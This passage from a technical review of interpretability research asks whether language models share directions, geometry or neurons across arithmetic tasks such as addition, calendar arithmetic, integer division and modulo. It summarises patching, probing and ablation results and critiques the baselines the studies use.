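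The theory does not justify inferring a shared division procedure from similar hidden states, for two reasons. It compares two networks that solve the same task, whereas integer division and modulo are different tasks in one network. It also gives a strong guarantee only when a network has little spare capacity, and language models have plenty. Each arithmetic operation in Llama-3-8B needed only about 1.5% of the neurons in a layer, so even if the theorem applied to transformers, it would guarantee a match for only about that share.

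## Whether two tasks share directions, geometry or neurons

Similarity scores such as CKA and RSA cannot distinguish shared directions from rotated ones or show which neurons a model used. Researchers therefore need interventions to test premise 3 of the inference, that the same components handle the same quantities in both tasks. They also have to decide what kind of sharing they are looking for.

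Two tasks share directions if the same small set of directions in the hidden state controls the answer in both. To test this, researchers can find the directions on floor-division prompts such as 47 // 9, then swap the components of the hidden states along those directions between modulo prompts and check whether the answers change as predicted.

Two tasks share geometry if they arrange the numbers in the same way but along different directions. Directions taken from one task then work poorly in the other, but a rotation fitted on some numbers will convert changes in one task into changes in the other, even for numbers not used in the fitting.

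Two tasks share neurons if they depend on the same ones. The test is to find the neurons that matter for integer division, switch them off during modulo, and check whether this does more damage than switching off the same number of random neurons.

Each neuron writes along its own fixed vector, so two tasks that use the same neurons also write along the same directions. But tasks that write along the same directions may not use the same neurons, because different neurons can add similar vectors. For example, a model could use two non-overlapping sets of neurons to write the answer 5 along the same directions for both kinds of division.

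### Learning a causal subspace

Researchers usually look for shared directions with distributed alignment search. They run the model on a base prompt and a donor prompt, then replace the base prompt's hidden state with

h′ = h_base + R(Rᵀh_donor − Rᵀh_base).

The columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length 1, and Rᵀh gives the position of a hidden state h along each of them. The formula moves the base state to the donor's positions along these directions and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. Suppose the base state is (2, 5, 1), the donor state is (7, 3, 4), and R contains the single direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The result is (3.5, 6.5, 1). The sum of the first two entries rises from 7 to the donor's 10, while their difference and the third entry are unchanged.

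R starts as a random set of directions. Researchers run the model with the swap in place and adjust R by gradient descent to make the answer they want more probable, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

The method finds different directions depending on which answer researchers train it to produce. If they train it to produce the donor's answer, it will find directions that hold that answer, which may reveal little about the steps that led to it. To find a quotient that the model uses to compute a remainder, they would have to train the method to produce the result the procedure gives with the donor's quotient, such as 341 in the earlier example of 1025 mod 57.

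### Addition and subtraction in text and images

Juan and colleagues used distributed alignment search to compare addition and subtraction in Gemma 4 12B, giving each problem as text or as a picture of that text. Both formats feed into the same hidden states, so the model could use the same directions for both. The numbers ran from 0 to 99, with no sum above 99 and no negative differences, which gives 5,050 problems for each operation. The comparisons used only problems that the model answered correctly in both formats.

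For each of the four conditions, the researchers learned 22 directions at layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer. They chose 22 because it was the smallest number they tried that kept at least 90% of the effect of 32 directions in every condition. Swaps along these directions made the model write the donor's whole answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

They then used the directions from one condition in another. Both hidden states came from the new condition, so they borrowed only the directions. Swaps work better in some conditions than in others, so they scored each transfer as

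recovery = (borrowed − random) / (own − random).

Each term is the share of swaps that produced the donor's answer when the swap used borrowed directions, random directions, or directions learned in the new condition. If these shares were 60%, 2% and 80%, the recovery would be (60 − 2)/(80 − 2), or about 74%.

Recovery averaged 77.3% between addition and subtraction in the same format, and 53.2% between text and images with the same operation. The averages imply about 38% when both the format and the operation changed. So the two operations shared directions to a considerable extent, and the two formats less so.

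To find out whether text and images shared a geometry, the team compared how the hidden state changed when the answer changed. Suppose the answer goes from 31 to 52. Let Δz_text be the resulting change along the 22 text directions and Δz_image the change along the 22 image directions. The researchers looked for the rotation Q and the single scale α that minimise

Σ |Δz_image − αQΔz_text|².

They then converted the changes from new text problems and added them to the hidden states for images, and did the same from images to text. Converting with the rotation alone raised recovery to 71.8%, and including the scale raised it to 91.4%. An unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and shear, reached 96.3%. The scale from text to images was about 0.65, so the same change in the answer moved the hidden state about two thirds as far for images as for text.

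The researchers obtained the 53.2% by intervening along the text directions while the model processed images, and the 91.4% by converting the change from text and applying it along the directions they had learned from images. The higher figure shows that changes in one format predict changes in the other, but a component that reads only the text directions could still miss much of the information in images. Scaling without rotation, one of the controls, recovered only 0.6%, but this control is weaker than it looks because the axes of each learned set start in a random orientation and had no reason to line up.

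### Directions for the next digit and the rest of the number

Some of the sharing between addition and subtraction must come from the way Gemma writes its answer. It writes one digit at a time and scores the ten digits by comparing the hidden state with ten fixed vectors. Only the differences between these vectors affect which digit scores highest, and those differences span nine dimensions. The vectors are the same for every task, so any two tasks that output a digit must use them.

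Juan and colleagues split their 22 directions into nine that contained all the overlap with the digit vectors and thirteen that had none. When they removed the digit vectors' span from the learned directions, fewer than 1% of swaps still worked. When they removed nine random dimensions instead, between 34% and 79% still worked.

The thirteen other directions held the rest of the number. The researchers combined two donors whose answers shared a first digit, such as 52 and 57, taking the nine directions from the first donor and the thirteen from the second. The model wrote the second donor's answer in 69.2% of cases and the first's in 3.7%. When the donors' answers differed in both digits, such as 52 and 67, it wrote the hybrid, 57, in 51.6% of cases. So the model has computed both digits by layer 43. It writes the first from the nine directions and keeps the second available for the next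 step.

The numbers were also arranged similarly along the thirteen directions in all four conditions. The team fitted rotations using 80 of the 100 possible answers, then tried to identify the other 20 by matching hidden states across conditions. The closest match was the right number 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Much of the arrangement also appears outside the learned directions, since thirteen random directions that didn't overlap with the digit vectors still reached 38.3%. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, gave similar results, although swaps controlled its answers only 30% to 40% of the time.

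To test whether this common arrangement comes from the calculation, the researchers gave Gemma prompts that need no calculation, such as "Repeat this number: 43 =". They compared hidden states along the thirteen directions learned from arithmetic, using one problem per number to keep the comparison fair. After a fitted rotation, the states for repeating a number matched the arithmetic states for the same number in 65.1% of cases, while the arithmetic conditions matched each other in 57.9%. By RSA, which involves no fitting, the arithmetic conditions were more similar to each other (0.633) than to the repeat task (0.518). The researchers did not swap states along the thirteen directions in the repeat task, but they did swap them along all 22 directions from text addition when the model repeated single digits. This changed the repeated digit in 49% of cases, though only 1.5% of swaps passed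 a stricter test of the model's whole output.

The model therefore has much of the same structure when it only copies a number. Juan and colleagues cautiously describe the thirteen directions as holding a numerical result, which several kinds of calculation can produce. Their choice of layer 43 supports this interpretation, since probes could already read the answer well from around layer 35. At layer 43, addition and subtraction may share a representation of the result rather than a procedure for computing it.

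The same applies to division, so a test for a shared procedure there would have to intervene on a quantity such as the quotient before the answer is available.

### Months, weekdays and hours

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, so it could compute "six months after August" by moving six steps around that circle. It could likewise use a circle of seven for weekdays and one of 24 for hours. These would be three separate procedures, none of which needs ordinary addition.

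Feucht and colleagues found that the model instead uses ordinary base-10 addition for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, for example, it adds 6 + 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Its mistakes already suggest this. If it were moving around a circle, the step from December to January would be no harder than any other. But it answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, and only 55% correctly when the answer went past December.

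The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs. They learned separate directions for the starting point, the number of steps and the result. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. In all three cyclic tasks, swaps of either input worked more than 90% of the time just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after it, success fell sharply, by about 80 percentage points for the starting month, and swaps of the result began to work. Plain addition changed at the same layer, although its two inputs were harder to separate (62% and 64%).

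This shows that the tasks share a location, but the model could run different procedures at the same layer. The researchers also looked for the circles at the last token, where the model does the addition. They could not reliably find a circle for the resulting month, weekday or hour until layers 22 to 25, after the MLP of layer 18 had combined the inputs.

#### Patching between the tasks

Next, Feucht and colleagues patched hidden states from one task into another, along the directions they had learned for both. Under the addition procedure, patching the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should give the answer February. At layer 18, these patches gave the predicted month about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching. Across all three tasks, patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

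In the other direction, patching "six months after August" into an addition prompt should make the model write 14. Patches from months produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers suggest the model does not track hundreds in these tasks because the sums are always small.

The reverse patches also distinguish the two explanations. A question whose sum is 3 and one whose sum is 15 both have the answer March, so they would be at the same point on a circle of twelve months. But patching from the first question made the model write 3, and patching from the second made it write 15. The hidden state therefore contained the full sum, which the model would not need if it moved round a circle of months.

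Weekdays fit this pattern less well. Patches between weekdays and addition were consistent only if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0. The researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

#### Steering with probes from addition

In the third test, Feucht and colleagues took the probes they had trained to read Fourier features from plain sums and used them to change the model's answers to the other tasks.

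If the probes for period T read a sine s and a cosine c, the number lies at a distance r = √(s² + c²) from the centre of its circle. To steer the model towards a sum n′, the researchers moved the hidden state until the probes read

s′ = αr sin(2πn′/T) and c′ = αr cos(2πn′/T).

For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. This puts the hidden state at 252 degrees on the circle of period 10. Steering the sum to 6 means moving the state to 216 degrees, with matching moves on the other circles, which should change the answer to June.

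Steering made the intended answers much more likely on average across prompts, but the researchers had to set α to 10, which places the number ten times as far from the centre as normal. Results also varied between prompts, and steering largely failed on "three months after January". The researchers think Fourier features at this layer do not fully determine what later layers do. The patches are stronger evidence because they used hidden states that the model had produced itself.

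#### The shared neurons

Finally, the team looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. To do this, they measured how much of the vector d that each neuron adds lies within the directions R for the result:

ω = |Rᵀd| / |d|.

This score is 1 if the whole vector lies within those directions and 0 if none of it does. A random vector would score about 0.06, since R covers 16 of the 4,096 dimensions for addition and √(16/4096) ≈ 0.06. The researchers set a threshold of 0.4 by eye. For addition, 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Sixteen passed for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28 for addition.

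The method itself produces part of this overlap. The directions for the four results overlap, so a neuron that writes along one set will tend to write along the others. Switching neurons off is a more independent test. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent for offsets within one cycle and for sums of numbers up to 100.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 left on in layer 18 | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
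|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

Switching off these 28 neurons did much more damage than switching off all the others in the layer, so all four tasks depend on the same neurons. Accuracy without them was still well above guessing, which means other parts of the model must also contribute.

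The neurons fall into groups that match the periods of the Fourier features. A neuron with period 10, for example, responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". Each neuron in a group adds a vector in the plane of that group's circle, and together the vectors point roughly to the angle of the sum. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just those two made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

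Inferring the model's procedure from the circle of months would therefore give the wrong answer. The finding covers only one model and questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February, the step that requires a remainder.

### The same calculation in symbols, words and code

Problems about months and hours are both addition in different wording. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* makes a similar comparison for all four basic operations, including integer division but not modulo. The researchers wrote each problem as an equation, as Python code and as a word problem, and ranked the neurons of Llama-3-8B separately for each format. They estimated every neuron's importance with a fast approximation, then patched the top 2,000 in each layer one at a time and kept the best 200.

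For integer division, 768 neurons in the last 16 layers were important in all three formats, an average of 48 per layer. The researchers then kept the shared neurons and replaced all other MLP neurons in those layers with their average values. For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all of its performance once the shared sets contained about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Performance on multiplication and division recovered more gradually as the sets grew. Replacing only the shared neurons greatly reduced performance, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect. These tests left attention and the earlier layers intact, so they do not show that the model reads a word problem and an equation in the same way.

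Another experiment used problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. In division, copying from a word problem to an equation corrected about 90%, but copying from code gave less consistent results. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost no failures.

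The researchers conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit. But both runs had the same operands and therefore the same correct answer, which probes can decode by layer 19. Copying neurons from layers 16 to 31 may just have copied that answer. Donors with different operands would help rule this out. The researchers describe such a control, but the results they discuss compare matching donors only with random neurons.

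### Addition and subtraction digit by digit

Neurons seem to overlap much less between different operations. *Modular Arithmetic*, whose title refers to separate modules for each digit, reports that Llama-3-8B uses largely different neurons for addition and subtraction. The study used three-digit problems with no carrying or borrowing, so each answer digit depends on only one pair of digits.

The researchers grouped problems by the pair of digits in one column, such as 7 and 1 in the units column of 347 + 231. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score,

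F = Σ n_c(μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²,

where n_c is the number of problems with digit pair c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on them, and μ is its overall mean. A neuron scores highly if its activation depends strongly on that pair of digits and little on anything else.

Patching confirmed that these neurons affect particular digits. Without patching, the model answers 347 + 231 with 578 and 261 + 512 with 773. If we copy the activations of the units neurons from the second problem into the first, the answer should become 573. For addition in Llama-3-8B, such patches changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. For subtraction, the rates were 49%, 19.5% and 51%.

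The researchers listed the 100 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for addition and for subtraction in each of layers 15 to 24. On average, the two lists shared 19% of their neurons for units, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds.

### What an overlap should be compared with

Each layer of Llama-3-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, so two random lists of 100 would share 100 × 100 / 14,336, or about 0.7 neurons on average. An overlap of 19%, or 19 neurons, is therefore about 27 times what we would expect by chance, and the 9.2% overlap for tens is about 13 times. The table applies the same calculation to the other studies.

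| Comparison | Neurons shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Months and addition, layer 18 (Feucht and colleagues) | 16 of 16 | 0.03 |
| Integer division in three formats, per layer (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*) | 48 of 200 | 0.04 |
| Addition and subtraction, units, per layer (*Modular Arithmetic*) | 19 of 100 | 0.7 |

All three overlaps are far above chance, but two unrelated tasks that use numbers might also score well above chance, because many neurons respond to numbers in general. As with similarity scores, a third task with the same operands, such as choosing the larger of two numbers, would be a better baseline than chance.

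We also need to know the highest overlap we could expect. Two lists of addition neurons made from different sets of problems would not match perfectly. If they shared 40% of their neurons, a 19% overlap between addition and subtraction would be almost half of that maximum. *Modular Arithmetic* does not report how much two such addition lists overlap.

The overlap also depends on the length of the lists, and the results for longer lists are odd. For tens in layer 16, addition and subtraction shared four neurons when the lists had 50 places, and still four when they had 1,000. Two random lists of 1,000 would share about 70. The most likely explanation is that one of the lists ran out of neurons that met the criteria, and the researchers still divided the number of shared neurons by the full list length. If so, some of the low percentages, including those for the top 100, are too low. The averages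 also hide large differences between layers. For hundreds, the overlap in the top 100 was 45% in layer 20 and zero in layer 24.

The same study's similarity scores also need to be compared with a baseline, the score for random pairs. Between layers 15 and 24, the score for additions with the same units digits fell from 0.84 to 0.58, while the score for random pairs fell from 0.72 to 0.34. The gap between them doubled from 0.12 to 0.24, so the fall in the first score alone does not show that the later layers are less specialised for that calculation. These scores compare additions with other additions, so they are not evidence about subtraction.

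### Why the studies may disagree

The studies suggest different amounts of sharing between tasks, partly because they measure different things. Juan and colleagues found that addition and subtraction largely share the directions that control the answer, while *Modular Arithmetic* reports that the two operations use mostly different neurons. Both could be true of a single model if separate neurons compute the sum and the difference, then write the result along the same directions for later layers to read. One study used Gemma 4 12B and the other Llama-3-8B, so this explanation still needs to be tested within one model.

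Some tasks are also more closely related than others. Finding the month six months after August is addition, so a model that can already add is likely to reuse the same neurons. Addition and subtraction are different operations that give different results from the same operands. The 28 shared neurons therefore suggest that a model can reuse neurons for the same operation in a new setting, but they are weaker evidence that it would share steps between two different operations. Integer division and modulo are also different operations on the same operands, though the identity a = bq + r gives them a possible step in common.

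The measured overlap also depends on how researchers select neurons. A neuron can respond strongly to a pair of digits and still have little effect on the answer, so selecting by Fisher score may include neurons that would rank low under patching. Selecting by the write score ω identifies neurons that add the result to the hidden state but can miss those that prepare the inputs. The earlier study of heuristics, which ranked neurons by patching, found an overlap of about 55% in Llama-3-8B, but it counted a neuron as shared if it mattered for any of three other operations.

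### Sharing beyond arithmetic

Models also reuse components outside arithmetic. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given length in words and a given final word. The model has to keep track of how many words remain.

The researchers replaced the hidden state at the token "-word", in phrases such as "10-word sentence", with the one from a prompt that specified a shorter sentence. From about layer 4 to layer 18, this made the model much more likely to write the final word early. Patching after layer 18 had little effect, so they looked in that layer for attention heads that read the length from this token. Three stood out, one most active early in the sentence, one around the middle and one just before the end.

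The model also tracks lengths that the prompt doesn't state. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be about as long. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters and replaced the hidden states at the tokens that closed the first two strings with states from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end close to the shorter length.

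That patch replaced all the model's hidden states at the closing tokens, so it does not isolate the three heads. The evidence that the tasks share these heads comes from their keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a token receives. Keys for stated and unstated lengths were most similar when the lengths corresponded, and the conversion between units such as words and characters was nearly linear (r² from 0.93 to 0.97). A search of ordinary text also found the heads active when the model was predicting the end of a quoted tweet or laying out a plain-text table.

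Sharing between arithmetic and the rest of language seems to be more limited. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* cites earlier experiments in which removing a model's arithmetic neurons badly damaged its arithmetic but had comparatively little effect on many other abilities. However, word problems still use many of the same neurons as equations in Llama-3-8B. In Gemma-2, the two form separate clusters of hidden states. If both findings hold within a single model, the two kinds of prompt could produce quite different hidden states and still depend on the same neurons for the calculation.

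## What is known about modulo and integer division

A limited literature search found no published study that compares a language model's hidden states on modulo prompts with those on integer-division prompts. It found none that reports similarity scores for pairs such as 47 // 9 and 47 mod 9, or that measures how many neurons or directions the two tasks share. Most of the evidence concerns only one of the two operations.

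Papers on small networks often study "modular division", which is a different operation from integer division or modulo. In *How to Tame Grokking* (2026), for example, dividing a by b means multiplying a by the inverse of b modulo 97, which is the number whose product with b leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The inverse of 9 is 54, because 9 × 54 = 486 = 5 × 97 + 1. Dividing 47 by 9 this way gives 47 × 54 mod 97 = 16, whereas ordinary division gives a quotient of 5 and a remainder of 2.

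### The number code in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark come closest to a direct comparison, because they tested one task of each kind, a // 5 and a mod 2, on the same model. They approximate the hidden state for a number a as

helix(a) = C · B(a),

where B(a) lists nine values: a itself, then the cosine and sine of its angle on circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 47 this gives

B(47) ≈ (47, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.98, 0.19).

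The matrix C, fitted by linear regression, turns these nine values into a full hidden state. With a single circle, the points would form a helix, because they would move along a line while going around the circle as the number increases.

They then patched the approximation for one number, such as 47 in 47 // 5, into another prompt, such as 83 // 5, and measured how much this raised the score of the first prompt's answer, 9. The table gives the average rise over 100 pairs of prompts, at the layer where it was largest. "PCA" keeps the nine main directions of variation, and "polynomial" replaces the circles with powers of a up to a⁹.

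| Task | GPT-J's accuracy | Full state | PCA | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 80.5% | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 89.6% | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| a // 5 | 97.8% | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 80.0% | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 95.6% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 95.6% | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

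They repeated the addition test on Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but ran the other five tasks only on GPT-J.

Integer division and modulo may depend on different parts of the code. For a // 5, the polynomial did exactly as well as the helix, so the circles had no advantage over a smooth curve that tracks size. For a mod 2, the circles did best, and adding the line did not help. This makes sense because 47 // 5 depends mostly on how large 47 is, while the circle of period 2 already encodes 47 mod 2. Goodfire compares the circles to a residue number system, which stores a number as a set of remainders. Such systems can add and multiply one remainder at a time, but division is hard because the quotient depends on all the remainders.

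The result for a mod 2 is less clear than it looks. A polynomial of degree nine can change direction at most eight times between 0 and 99, so it cannot switch back and forth with each odd and even number. The polynomial still raised the score of the right answer by 0.88, almost as much as the full state did. Part of that rise may come from removing a number that led to the wrong answer, without supplying one that leads to the right answer. Measuring the gap between the scores of 0 and 1 would help to separate the effect of removing the old number from that of supplying a new one.

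Even a clear result on both tasks would not show that GPT-J solves them with the same procedure. The prompts were "Output ONLY a number. 47//5=" and "Output ONLY a number. 47 modulo 2=". They are identical up to 47, and tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the hidden state for 47 is the same in both tasks at every layer. It would also be the same if the next word were "plus". The model's processing can differ only at later tokens, and Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the processing there only for addition.

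A model can also store its operands in a convenient form without computing much from them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* reports that after ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B on arithmetic, probes could decode a mod 10 and b mod 10 from the model, but (a + b) mod 10 was nearly absent.

a // 5 and a mod 2 have different divisors, so they are not the quotient and remainder of the same division. Comparing a // 9 with a mod 9 would be more informative, because 9 is not one of the usual periods that have their own circle.

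### A network that computes both answers

It is possible for a transformer to get the quotient and the remainder from one procedure. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved this by describing a seven-layer network that does so. The network uses its own text positions as a number line. Suppose a token holds the number 47, the divisor is 9, and the text is at least 47 tokens long. The layers then work as follows:

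1. Every position i looks for the position i / 9. Position 45 finds position 5, so it marks itself as a multiple of 9 and stores the quotient 5. Position 47 looks for 5.22 and finds no exact match.
2. Every position copies the quotient from the nearest multiple of 9 at or before it. Positions 45, 46 and 47 now all hold 5.
3. Every position computes the numbers of the two positions before it.
4. Every position checks whether those two positions hold the same quotient as it does.
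5. Every position counts the positions up to and including itself that hold its quotient, leaving out the first. Position 47 counts 46 and 47, so its remainder is 2.
6. The token that holds the number 47 attends to position 47 and copies both the quotient, 5, and the remainder, 2.
7. The last layer clears the intermediate values.

The fifth layer counts by averaging, since attention averages over the tokens it selects. Position 47 attends equally to positions 46 and 47. Position 46 supplies a 1 and position 47 a 0, so the average is 1/2, which the network's normalisation step converts into a code for 2.

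This network computes the quotient as a step towards the remainder but never multiplies it by 9. Its final hidden state contains both the quotient and the remainder, whether the prompt is for integer division or modulo. A probe would therefore find the quotient on modulo prompts, and the states for the two tasks could be almost identical. The network needs only seven layers, and Llama-3-8B has 32, so depth alone does not rule out a shared procedure in a model of that size.

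Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may never find them, and they did not train a network to divide. They wanted division as a tool for moving information in networks that recognise regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with fixed memory can check. The proof also assumes an idealised form of attention that attends only to the highest-scoring tokens. The number being divided cannot be larger than its token's position in the text, so the method would not work for a short question about 1025 mod 57.

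### How remainders pass between digits

Schoolbook long division is another way to get both answers at once. It reads the dividend from left to right. If r is the remainder so far, d the next digit, B the number base and m the divisor, each step computes

next digit of the quotient = ⌊(rB + d) / m⌋

next remainder = (rB + d) mod m.

Long division of 1025 by 57 starts with the first three digits, 102, which contain 57 once and leave 45. Bringing down the last digit gives 455, which contains 57 seven times and leaves 56, so the quotient is 17 and the remainder is 56. A model that divided like this would need a remainder to find each later digit of the quotient, so even an integer-division prompt would involve modulo. In the quotient-first procedure, the model would instead need the quotient to find the remainder.

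*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes small transformers that seem to have trouble with the intermediate remainders in long division. With a one-digit divisor, the networks learned the first digit of the quotient much faster than the others, because it doesn't depend on an earlier remainder. With longer divisors, a one-layer network performed poorly, which the paper attributes to errors accumulating in the remainders. However, accuracy on the units digit stayed high, which is surprising if errors accumulate, because long division produces that digit last.

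*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* tests the role of the remainder more directly. The study trained 12-layer transformers from scratch to compute ⌊n/3⌋ for numbers up to 200,000, written in different bases with one token per digit. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* reports how many different training numbers a network needed to reach 90% accuracy on new ones within 30,000 training steps:

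| Base | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 434 | 425 |
| 12 | 534 | 472 |
| 8 | 3,156 | 2,408 |
| 10 | 3,244 | 3,306 |
| 16 | 3,390 | 3,381 |
| 20 | 3,541 | 3,711 |

Bases 6 and 12 needed about a seventh as many numbers as the others because of how the remainder on division by 3 changes from one digit to the next. If r is the remainder so far and d is the current digit, the next remainder in base 6 is (6r + d) mod 3. Since 6r is always a multiple of 3, this equals d mod 3, which depends only on the current digit. In base 10, 10r leaves the same remainder as r on division by 3, so the next remainder is (r + d) mod 3, which depends on every digit so far.

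For example, 47 is 115 in base 6. When divided by 3, these digits leave remainders of 1, 1 and 2, which a network can compute in any order. Each digit of the quotient then depends only on the digit of 115 in the same position and the one before it. The quotient's digits are 0, 2 and 3, so it is 23 in base 6, or 15.

The study initially predicted that the base would make little difference, because remainders in long division travel from left to right, the order in which the network writes its answer. However, it found a similar advantage for bases 6 and 12 on a task built around 3n + 1, where carries travel from right to left, so the direction of travel does not explain the result. In the easy cases on both tasks, the value passed on from each digit does not depend on the value passed into it. This explanation is incomplete, because among the four harder bases the number of examples needed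 rose with the base, while the study's measure of dependence between digits predicted the opposite.

The same reasoning applies to other divisors in base 10. Division by 2 or 5 is easy because both are factors of ten, while division by 3, 7, 9 or 57 requires information from several digits. Both divisors that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested were easy in this sense. But GPT-J reads each number in their prompts as a single token, so it may never pass remainders between digits. The comparison is more relevant to models that read one digit at a time, such as Gemma 4 12B.

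### Layers that lose the right quotient

A model can also compute a quotient and then fail to output it. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in Llama 3.2 3B. They used prompts of the form "The result of x / y is", with no instruction to round down, so the task was ordinary division. At each layer, they trained a probe built from sine waves to read the correct result from the hidden state.

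The model answered only 5.9% of the division problems correctly, but in 94.4% of its errors, a probe at one or more layers recovered the correct result, compared with 56.8% for subtraction and 26.3% for multiplication. Layer 5 seemed especially disruptive, since in over 10% of division problems the probe for the previous layer recovered the correct result and the probe for layer 5 did not.

The 94.4% is probably a generous estimate of how often the model had worked out the answer, because the probes get one attempt per layer and a single success counts. Quotients are also easy to guess if the operands are random. If x and y are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 999, the rounded-down quotient is 0 in about half of cases and 1 in another quarter. A useful baseline would be how often at least one probe's output matches the answer to a different problem.

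The researchers then separately removed each of the three layers that most often lost the right result. Each removal reduced division errors, by between 27% and 64%. If accuracy started at 5.9%, that would raise it to between about 31% and 66%. Removing a layer cannot supply a missing step of the calculation, so such large gains would suggest that many errors arise after the model has done the necessary calculation. But Štefánik and colleagues caution that the probes recovered very few correct results from the lower layers, which limits how widely the method applies. That observation is also hard to reconcile with the 10% figure for layer 5.

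Moving the hidden state towards a vector that the probe decodes as the right answer corrected up to 42% of division errors across three models. This shows that later layers can use a number in this form, but it is little evidence of how a model divides, because the method requires knowing the answer in advance.

The hidden state still contains the operands when the model gets the answer wrong. Videla's draft article *Arithmetic Without Numbers* describes a system that reads the operation and both operands from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, mainly at layer 22, and passes them to an ordinary calculator. On division with remainder, the system gave the right answer 90.9% of the time, compared with about 22% for the model alone. Shared operands alone could therefore make the hidden states for modulo and integer division look alike at layer 22, even on problems the model gets wrong.

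### Wrong remainders from GPT-4.1 and Gemma-2-2B

Errors can give some evidence about models whose hidden states are not public. An informal online post, *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?*, describes a test of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the prompt "What is 1025 modulo 57? Answer with the number only." The right answer is 56. The model gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%, although a remainder on division by 57 cannot exceed 56.

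The post's author then tried every dividend from 970 to 1025. The model's most probable answer was usually within 3 of the correct one, and the model was more accurate on smaller dividends. For 1018, where the remainder is 49, it gave 52 a probability of 60% and 53 a probability of 40%.

A quotient off by one would not explain these answers, since it would give 113 or −1 for 1025. Computing 57 × 17 as 966 rather than 969 might explain them, since it would give the model's preferred answers, 59 for 1025 and 52 for 1018. But the quotient is 17 for every dividend in the range, so the same mistake would also have added 3 to the answers for the smaller dividends, where the model did better.

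Rotation on a circle of 57 positions does not fit well either, because overshooting 56 by three positions would give 2. A model could still get 59 by combining a learned remainder with ordinary addition. The remainder of 1000 is 31, so if the model stored it as 34, added 25 and then failed to subtract 57, it would answer 59. Llama-3.1-8B makes a similar mistake with months, where it often adds correctly but fails to convert the sum.

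Approximate rules fit the near misses most easily, because a rule that links dividends around 1020 to remainders around 50 could also favour numbers slightly above 56. Llama-3-8B uses rules of this general kind for division. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* lists a neuron in the model's last layer that responds to quotients divisible by 5 and raises the scores of numbers such as 320 and 360. But that study did not test modulo, and some set of approximate rules could produce almost any small error.

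A commenter on the post found a different error in Gemma-2-2B. Given "15 mod 7 =", the model ranked 8 as the most likely next token and the correct answer, 1, as the second most likely. Since 8 = 15 − 7, the model may have stopped repeated subtraction one step early, or used a quotient of 1 instead of 2. It may also have treated "mod" as a minus sign. Even a circle of period 7 could produce this error, because 1 and 8 share a position on it, so the model would need some other way to exclude 8. The commenter linked to a tool for tracing the model's computation on this prompt but had not analysed that computation.

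An error pattern can suggest the wrong cause even when there are many examples. When GPT-J gave a wrong number for a sum, it was too low by 10 in 45.7% of cases and too high by 10 in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected a problem with carrying as the explanation, although the errors look like one. If the model had failed to carry, answers that were too low by 10 should have been especially common when the units digits added up to 10 or more, and they found that this was not the case.

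For modulo, researchers could test many divisors and check whether the errors tend to be multiples of the divisor, but both the quotient-first procedure and repeated subtraction would produce that pattern.

### A test that swaps the quotient

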